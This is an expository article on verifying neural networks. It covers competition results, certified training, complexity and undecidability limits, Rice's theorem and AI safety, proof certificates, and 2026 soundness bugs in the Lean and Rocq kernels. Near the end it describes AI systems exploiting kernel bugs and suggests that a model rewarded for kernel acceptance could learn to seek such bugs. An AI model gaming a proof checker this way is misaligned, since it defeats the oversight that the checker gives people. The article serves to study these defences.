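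Another entrant, SuperSimple, helps to show what splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN. If the bounds are too loose, it stops without an answer instead of splitting. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, designed it as a baseline. The table compares it with the winner on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Statements | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Proved by SuperSimple |
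|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 120 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 54 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 161 |
| Database and video-streaming control | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 | 0 | 26 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 0 |
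| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Bounds alone were almost enough for malware detection, but on ACAS Xu they proved fewer than half of the true statements. They proved none for CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, partly because the people who built those benchmarks had removed every statement that plain CROWN could prove. Simple methods did much better at refutation. SuperSimple found 662 counterexamples on safeNLP, as many as the winner.

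A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 77 undecided for vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. One reason is that some of the VGGNet-16 statements let only a single pixel change. Another is that transformers multiply variable quantities together and use functions such as the exponential, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers had shrunk the vision transformers to only two or three layers to make verification feasible.

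Of the 209 statements that α,β-CROWN failed to settle, 199 concerned the local robustness of image classifiers. The largest group involved transformers, followed by CIFAR-100 with 40. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer statements. But the designers had filtered out most transformer statements with counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof among them.

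The overall success rate of 94% may not hold for the properties an engineer might care about, because designers choose the size of the input region, sometimes discard easy statements and often simplify the network first. The database networks, for instance, originally formed a tree, in which one network chose which other network to run. Many verifiers could not handle this choice, so the designers replaced the tree with a single larger network.

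### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Ordinary training rewards a network for correct answers on its training examples but does nothing to keep a verifier's bounds tight. The resulting networks typically have many *unstable* units, which can be active or inactive within the input region, and the verifier has to approximate each one or split it into cases. The property is also often false, because a small change to the image alters the answer.

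Two networks can even compute exactly the same function and differ in how hard they are to verify. For any number c,

z = c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z)

If z lies between 1 and 3, a ReLU applied to z is always active and needs no approximation. Rewriting z as 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) leaves its value unchanged but introduces two unstable units, whose inputs can be either positive or negative. The Relusplitter benchmark contains networks deliberately made harder to verify in this general way, by turning stable units into unstable ones without changing the output. The verifier α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 of the benchmark's statements, proving 96, while SuperSimple proved only 28.

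Adversarial training is the most direct attempt to make a network robust. At each training step, an attack such as projected gradient descent searches for a slightly altered version of the training image that the network gets badly wrong, and the network trains on that version. This makes networks much more resistant to similar attacks. However, De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that verifiers still fail to certify such networks in a reasonable time. The attack finds one bad image at a time, and training on it does not make it easier to reason about all the other nearby images.

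*Certified training* puts part of the verifier into the training process. A training algorithm works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. Ideally it would reduce the largest loss anywhere in the region around each training image. Calculating that number exactly is as hard as verification, but it lies between two others that are easier to obtain:

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

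The adversarial loss is computed on the worst image that an attack found, whereas the verified loss is computed from a bound on the network's outputs. Reducing this second loss therefore pushes the weights towards values for which the bound proves robustness.

In practice, the very loose bounds of IBP have produced better networks than tighter bounds have. De Palma attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of the IBP bounds, which make them easier to optimize. However, training on IBP bounds alone has a serious drawback. Because the intervals overestimate the possible outputs, the network has to become less sensitive to its input than robustness requires, and it loses useful distinctions between classes.

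Newer methods therefore mix the two losses. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe two of the strongest. MTL-IBP uses

w × verified loss + (1 − w) × adversarial loss

where w sets the balance between them. SABR applies IBP to a smaller box placed around an image that an attack has found. The bound from the smaller box doesn't cover the whole region, so it is not a proof. That is acceptable during training, because a complete verifier checks the full region afterwards.

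The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports it alongside the share that withstands AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The true share of robust images is at least the certified accuracy, since a verifier may run out of time, and at most the AutoAttack share, since the attacks may miss a counterexample.

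Most comparisons use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allow each colour value to change by up to two or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255 (written 2/255 and 8/255). For the 2026 competition, Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images.

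| Largest change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Images left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Seven-layer, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Seven-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Seven-layer, wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Guaranteeing robustness to changes of two steps therefore lowers plain accuracy by roughly ten percentage points or more, and guaranteeing it for eight steps lowers accuracy by more than thirty. The eight-step guarantee also covers only about one image in three. De Palma mentions two other ways to get a guarantee, which are calculating a limit on how quickly a network's outputs can change and randomized smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability. Both work best when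 the size of a change is measured as the straight-line distance between two images, not as the largest change to any single colour value.

At 2/255 the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but it isn't necessarily less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on more of its images. If all of its undecided images were robust, its true robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the narrower network.

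Training methods are also difficult to compare because each has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered images against certified accuracy, and earlier papers usually reported only one combination of settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos used automated search to find many combinations for each method, keeping those where neither accuracy could improve without lowering the other. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, their results for SABR and MTL-IBP were better than those in the original publications and in CTBench, a 2025 comparison by Mao and colleagues that had also tuned the methods systematically. SABR generally did better when accuracy on unaltered images mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did.

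When every method was properly tuned, the apparent progress of recent years was smaller, especially for larger changes to the image. Some of the reported gains had come from comparing carefully tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones.

De Palma tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network learns to predict the correct labels and to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer, while a certified-training loss keeps its bounds tight. This significantly improved the balance between plain and certified accuracy on standard image datasets. The new networks also had much higher certified robustness than their teachers, which suggests that a network can learn useful features from a model that is hard to verify.

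Even networks trained to make proofs easier can take a lot of computing to check. Besides the four CIFAR-10 networks, Kaulen tested two on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. Those attempts alone would take nearly 35 days if run one after another. The competition included 60 statements about these networks, 18 of which Kaulen's tests had left unanswered at that limit, and allowed an average of six minutes for each. α,β-CROWN proved 27, refuted 11 and did not settle the other 22.

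## Limits set by computational complexity and undecidability

Each of the 22 statements that α,β-CROWN left open in that last test is either true or false, and a complete verifier would determine which if it ran for long enough. Complexity theory studies how this running time grows with the size of the problem. Verifying a fixed ReLU network is always possible, but slow in the worst case. Some questions about recurrent networks and transformers are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case, even with unlimited time.

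### A logic puzzle written as a network

The standard problem for judging how hard other problems are is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause has at most three terms, as in "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". A proposed solution is quick to check, so 3-SAT is in the class NP. It is also *NP-complete*, meaning that a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. Nobody has found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is at most a polynomial, such as n³, in the size n of the formula. The P versus NP question is whether such an algorithm exists.

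Translating 3-SAT into networks proves that verification is at least as hard. Edoardo Manino did this for the SAT ReLU benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues include in their report on the 2025 competition. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not xᵢ" becomes 1 − xᵢ. Each clause can then become one ReLU unit:

max(0, 1 − the sum of the clause's terms)

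If the inputs are all 0 or 1, each clause's unit outputs 1 when every term in the clause is false and 0 otherwise. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", the unit computes max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂). The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so it equals 1 only when every clause is true.

Fractions would spoil the translation. If every input is ½, the terms of a three-term clause add up to 1½ and its unit outputs 0, whatever the formula. The network therefore needs two more units per variable, which compute

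max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

This function equals x up to ½ and 1 − x after that, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at 0 and 1. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these values. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. With v variables and c clauses, the network has a single layer of c + 2v hidden units, and a program can construct it quickly. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

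The benchmark contains 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't. They have up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. The largest network has only about 700 hidden units, but the variables in its formula can be set in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Manino built the set to catch bugs, since the right answer in each case is known in advance.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. The hint is a list of which units are active, which takes one bit per unit. As in branch and bound, fixing the active units makes the network linear, with the condition z ≥ 0 on the input of each active unit and z ≤ 0 on the input of each inactive one. If the precondition and postcondition are also linear, a linear program can check the hint in polynomial time, either finding a counterexample that matches it or showing that there is none.

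Katz and colleagues gave the original NP-completeness proof in *Reluplex*, and Manino's construction builds on theirs. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in both parts of the original proof, membership in NP and NP-hardness. They showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, one output, and weights and biases limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

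Deciding whether a property has a counterexample is NP-complete. A counterexample is a short proof that the property is false, but nobody knows whether every true property has a short proof. A branch-and-bound proof may have to list exponentially many cases.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, so it is compatible with the winner's 94% success rate in the 2026 competition. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating a network's highest output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, for any fixed factor, every polynomial-time bounding method is off by more than that factor on some networks.

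### Networks with few inputs

Having few inputs reduces the number of cases a verifier may have to check, but not always enough to make checking them all practical. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, so a program can verify it by listing the regions and checking each one. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each, there are at most roughly n^(hd) regions. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is far below the 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, but still too many regions to enumerate.

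Froese and colleagues asked whether d could be removed from the exponent, so that the running time would be some function of d, however fast-growing, multiplied by a fixed polynomial in the size of the network. They proved that no such algorithm exists, assuming that no algorithm can find a clique (k points in a graph that are all connected to each other) in time of the same form, with k in place of d. This is the standard assumption FPT ≠ W[1]. The proof turns the search for a clique into a network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to k.

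Depth alone can make verification hard. Froese and colleagues show that finding an input that gives a positive output is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, provided the number of layers can grow. A deep network can fold its input repeatedly. For example, the function 2max(0, x) − 2max(0, 2x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying the function twice gives two peaks, and applying it ten times, which takes only 20 units, gives 512.

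### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many results in this area assumed more than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time as a polynomial multiplied by

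2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model found on 16 October with no human input. Both refutations have Lean versions. According to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof about a month later, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

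None of this makes existing networks easier to verify. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses; no computer could store a larger formula.

Even in theory, the improvement does not carry over directly to networks. As Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity, it does not speed up Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The best known algorithms for n numbers take about 2^(n/2) steps. A network can express this problem with two hidden units per number. These are the same units that force each input to 0 or 1, and the output adds up the chosen numbers. A verifier that ran in time subexponential in the number of hidden units would therefore also beat the best known algorithms for Subset Sum.

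NP-completeness does not depend on ETH, so it still holds. P versus NP remains open. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have regarded VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

The refutation removed the support for an important claim about verification. Froese and colleagues had shown that, if ETH holds, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers. They concluded that listing the regions one by one was "essentially optimal". Their translation from cliques to networks is still correct, but the bound they drew from it is now unproven, though it may still be true.

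Their other result still holds because it assumes only FPT ≠ W[1], which the new algorithms do not refute. However, this assumption rules out less. It excludes an exponent that stays fixed as d grows, but allows one that grows slowly, such as √d. For a network with 100 inputs, an exponent of √d instead of d would give n¹⁰ instead of n¹⁰⁰.

Theorists have already proposed replacements for ETH. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes a hypothesis of Szeider's about cliques in a k × k grid of points. This hypothesis is newer and less tested than ETH, but it would again imply that the exponent for finding a clique of size k grows in proportion to k. It would also restore Froese and colleagues' bound, because the number of inputs to their networks is proportional to k.

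*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns instead to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, that no algorithm solves logic formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. If this hypothesis is true, the SAT ReLU construction implies that no verifier can settle every network with k hidden units in 2^(k^0.99) steps, even with an extra polynomial factor. Worst-case verification would then be nearly as slow as under ETH.

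### Questions that no algorithm can answer

The classic undecidable question is whether a program ever finishes. Suppose an algorithm A could decide this for every program. Someone could then write a program G that runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A outputs "finishes", and stops immediately if A outputs "never finishes". A is wrong about G in either case, so A cannot exist. Alan Turing published a proof of this kind in 1936.

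Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is "labels photograph x* as a yield sign". For any program P, someone can write a classifier that runs P, ignores the result, and then labels every photograph as a yield sign. This classifier has the property exactly when P finishes. An algorithm that decided the property for all classifiers could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which is impossible.

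The undecidability argument applies only to classifiers that might run forever. A feed-forward network stops after a fixed number of steps, so it cannot contain an arbitrary program P. For a ReLU network and a property with linear conditions, branch and bound always finishes with the right answer, though it may take longer than the age of the universe.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network feeds its own results back in at the next step, so it can run indefinitely. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with exact arithmetic can simulate any computer program. The main trick is to store a whole stack of bits in one number q between 0 and 1:

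- To add a bit b on top, replace q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To read the top bit, calculate 4q − 2, then raise a negative result to 0 and lower a result above 1 to 1.
- To remove the top bit b, replace q with 4q − (2b + 1).

For example, adding a 1 to an empty stack (q = 0) gives q = ¾. Reading it gives 4 × ¾ − 2 = 1, and removing it returns q to 0. Simple units can perform these operations, and two such stacks provide unlimited memory. Whether a given recurrent network will ever produce a particular output is therefore undecidable in general.

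The proof depends on exact numbers of unlimited length. It uses two binary digits to store each bit, so an ordinary 32-bit number, with 24 significant binary digits, can hold only about a dozen bits. With numbers of fixed size, the network has finitely many states. On a constant input it must eventually repeat a state and then loop, so the question becomes decidable. This may be of little practical help, because a hundred 32-bit numbers allow up to 2³²⁰⁰ states. Limiting the number of steps is often more useful. Fifty steps of a recurrent network are equivalent to a feed-forward network with fifty copies of its layers, which an ordinary verifier can analyse.

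The problem takes another form for transformers, the networks behind language models. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025), Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange studied encoders, which read a whole sequence in one pass. They asked whether any input sequence makes a given encoder produce an accepting output, which is the same as searching for a counterexample to a property of every possible text. They proved that this question is undecidable for encoders as theorists usually model them, with no limit on the length of the sequence or the precision of the numbers.

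Here every run ends, and the difficulty is that there are infinitely many inputs. A program can try all sequences in order of length and will eventually find an accepting one if it exists. If none exists, the search never ends, so it never establishes that the property holds.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found that the problem becomes decidable when the numbers have a fixed size. In some of these cases it is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. A deployed language model also accepts only prompts up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though far too large to try them all.

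### Rice's theorem and AI safety

An AI system is a program and safety is a property of its behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no single algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe. It is still possible to prove a property of one particular program, as software engineers regularly do, or to build a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown". The theorem therefore doesn't support the common argument that nobody can prove an AI system safe.

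*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, even if it is allowed to answer "unknown". In the paper, a system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, *trusted* if people assume that it is safe, and an *AGI* only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

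Panigrahy and Sharan's basic proof uses a program much like G. The program loops forever if system A answers that it always finishes, and otherwise ends at once. A safe A cannot give that answer, because giving it would make it false. The program therefore ends. A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that the program finishes, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar limits for planning, for finding paths in graphs, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of firm answers.

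The theorem is correct, but its definition of AGI is very demanding, since failing on one purpose-built program is enough to disqualify a system. A second verifier that takes A's safety as a premise could settle that program. The proof also does not rule out establishing that A is safe, and it relies on A being safe. Panigrahy and Sharan note that real deployments could use more practical definitions.

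The usual reply to the argument from Rice's theorem is that developers can build systems from a class for which proofs are feasible, so they do not have to verify arbitrary programs. Lean, for example, normally accepts a recursive function for use in proofs only if it can establish that the function always terminates. It may reject a function that does terminate until the programmer supplies a proof of termination. For neural networks, a developer can choose a feed-forward design and use certified training.

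This reply removes the logical obstacle, but the restriction can reduce performance. Certified training lowers accuracy even on small photographs, and nobody has shown that a provable class contains systems as capable as today's largest models. Developers also still need a precise definition of "safe".

Systems that write and run their own code are harder to keep within such a class, because the new code may fall outside it. A developer could require a machine-checked proof with each new program, or stop every program after a fixed number of steps. A program's behavior on a given input in its first billion steps is decidable, because one can run it and observe the result. Both rules would also block or interrupt some harmless programs.

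## Checking that a proof is correct

A reader can rerun a counterexample, but must either trust an answer of "proved" or find a way to check the reasoning behind it.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

The competition's organisers usually don't know in advance which statements are true. If two tools disagree, the tool that reported a counterexample must supply it, and if the counterexample is valid, the other tool's "proved" counts as an error. In the regular track of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 errors by SobolBox, 5 by NeuralSAT and 2 by CORA. These figures include refutations without a valid counterexample.

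They then counted again, this time accepting counterexamples that fell short of breaking the property by up to one millionth.

| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, with tolerance | Accepted proofs, no tolerance | Accepted proofs, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
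| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

In every row, the number of accepted proofs falls by exactly as much as the number of errors rises. The extra errors were therefore "proved" answers that a newly accepted counterexample contradicted. α,β-CROWN had no errors under either rule.

The organisers tried the tolerance because computers round differently, so some counterexamples violated a property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that rechecked them. A tolerance lets these count, but it can also count inputs that don't violate the property. In the two-unit network from the section on proof methods, the output y never exceeds 2, so the statement "y is at most 2" is true. With a tolerance of one millionth, any y above 1.999999 counts as a violation, so the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, which gives exactly 2, is accepted as a counterexample. A verifier that had correctly proved the statement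 would then lose points for it. SobolBox's 437 errors may therefore include many correct proofs, but the table doesn't show how many.

Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the property's limits, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of the reference software. If the output broke the property exactly, the counterexample counted against any tool that had answered "proved". If the output fell short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample kept its points, but no other tool lost any. The reference software also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case still depends partly on which software the organisers chose.

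None of these rules catches a false proof unless some tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by planting a counterexample in each test problem. Its designers choose the counterexamples first, then train a network to give wrong answers on them and correct, robust answers on most other inputs. The usual attacks tend to miss the planted inputs, so a verifier has to attempt a proof, and any answer of "proved" reveals a bug. The designers planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks of several types and found bugs in three of the best-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

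The method depends on keeping the counterexamples secret from the people who build the verifiers. Even then, a verifier that passes may have bugs that these 26 networks don't trigger.

### Certificates for a whole proof

The certificate for a branch-and-bound proof is a tree. Each fork splits the problem into cases, and each leaf holds a short demonstration that its case contains no counterexample.

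Proving that y is at most 2.5 for the two-unit network requires a tree with three leaves. A counterexample would have y above 2.5, and each leaf rules this out by scaling some of the limits on the inputs and adding them up.

| Case | What holds for y | Limits and their multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | y ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1), ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | y = x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
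| Both active | y = 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

In the last case, for example, doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2. Since y = 2x₁, y cannot be above 2.5. The checker has to confirm that the forks cover every case, that the line used in the first row lies above the ReLU, and that the arithmetic is correct. It doesn't have to choose which unit to split or search for the multipliers, the two tasks that take up most of a verifier's complicated code.

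*Farkas' lemma*, a classical theorem, guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some choice of multipliers combines them into a contradiction such as 0 < −0.5. Every correctly closed leaf therefore has a certificate of this kind, provided its constraints are linear.

Marabou can produce such trees. Its certificates list one multiplier for each equation that describes the network, and the checker applies the limits on individual variables itself. Marabou uses two equations per ReLU unit and one per output, so a leaf for an ACAS Xu network needs up to 605 multipliers. Each leaf is easy to check, but the certificate for a hard property could have a million leaves and up to 605 million multipliers.

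The first checker for these certificates was an ordinary C++ program that rounded its numbers, so it could have had the same kinds of bugs as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a checker written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the program that runs is the one the proof is about. The new checker also calculates with exact numbers. They proved that if it accepts a certificate, the constraints at the root of the tree have no solution. Proving Marabou itself correct would be close to infeasible, because it is a large library that runs on several platforms.

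On two benchmarks, the Imandra checker took on average about 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking. Exact arithmetic is much slower than rounded arithmetic, which probably explains part of the difference. The extra time may be acceptable for a small aircraft controller that changes once a year, but it would be harder to justify for the CIFAR-10 networks, where some proofs already reach the time limit.

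Verifiers often simplify large networks before analysing them, and existing certificates do not cover the simplification. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the proof in two. One part proves the property for a simpler network, and the other proves that the result carries over to the original. In the two-unit example, the simpler function could be x₁ + 2, which is never above 3. Since y is never above x₁ + 2, y is also at most 3. Existing tools can already produce a certificate for the simpler network. The paper adds a method for certifying the link to the original, which Elboher and colleagues describe as preliminary.

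Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, who developed NeuralSAT, wrote *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) with Matthew Dwyer. Kaulen and colleagues cite the paper as part of a growing body of research on certificates for networks.

### Bugs in the kernels of proof assistants

A certificate checker proved correct in Imandra is only as reliable as Imandra, and a Lean proof about a network depends on Lean's kernel being correct. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof about a famous open problem.

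The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. If the number is even, it is halved; otherwise, it is tripled and one is added. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean detected no gaps in it, and a second checker, nanoda, also accepted it.

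The proof worked only because of a bug, which *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect. Lean users can define a data type in terms of itself, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. The kernel handles such definitions by generating an extra type. If the outer type had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the generated type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a malformed expression in that parameter and use it to prove False, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

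On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because Lean rejects the malformed expression before it reaches the kernel, so the attack needed a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly. De Moura rejects the suggestion to restrict such programs, because an attacker could bypass the restriction, for example by writing Lean's compiled files by hand. The kernel therefore has to catch bad definitions itself.

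Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, did not have this bug. It checked the part of the definition that Lean's kernel skipped. But nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the disproof used an expression that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week earlier, so only the old version of nanoda accepted the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

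De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the attack needed two different bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, disagrees. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing proofs for later checking takes a lot of memory, and he argues that systems designed this way tend to put too much into the kernel. Isabelle instead relies on a programming language that lets only the kernel's own functions create theorems, so it doesn't need to store proofs. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

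Evidence published two days later favours independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes. It found several, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. This suggests that the two programs rarely share mistakes, although these came from a deliberate search and are not cases where nanoda kept a false theorem out of circulation. A second checker adds much less protection if it shares its design with the first. Another checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

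AI makes such bugs easier to find. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin discovered another kernel bug, fixed on 22 July, "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol". Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes de Moura's comment that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." This matters most for proofs that an AI system writes, because a model rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof could learn to look for kernel bugs, while a person is unlikely to hit on one by accident.

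Rocq also had serious bugs that year. Rocq requires recursive functions to terminate, because otherwise a function that only calls itself could serve as a "proof" of anything. In August, Red Hat (2026) recorded that the part of the kernel that enforces this rule failed to check some calls between functions defined together. A second bug affected Rocq's *universes*, the levels that prevent paradoxes by stopping a type from containing itself. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) lists a fix in the Fedora Linux packages, and Red Hat closed the report on 6 October.

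### Kernels that have been proved correct

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers and proving one correct. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and comes with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The theorem states that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Since False has no such model, con-leche should never accept a proof of it.

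Con-leche is also fast. It checks the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checks the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way to go unnoticed.

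Project size is also becoming a problem. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines of code, but Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million and another recent project has more than 50 million. De Moura writes that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

A perfect kernel can still accept a theorem that means something other than what its readers think. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, addresses this in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He proposes four questions for anyone told that a result "is checked in Lean":

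1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

To show how a statement can go wrong, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake.

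A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one in a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. If a statement requires (p + q) − n = 0 instead of p + q = n, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even n from 6 upwards. Karazoupis used a trick of this kind, and six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 added up to the right total only once.

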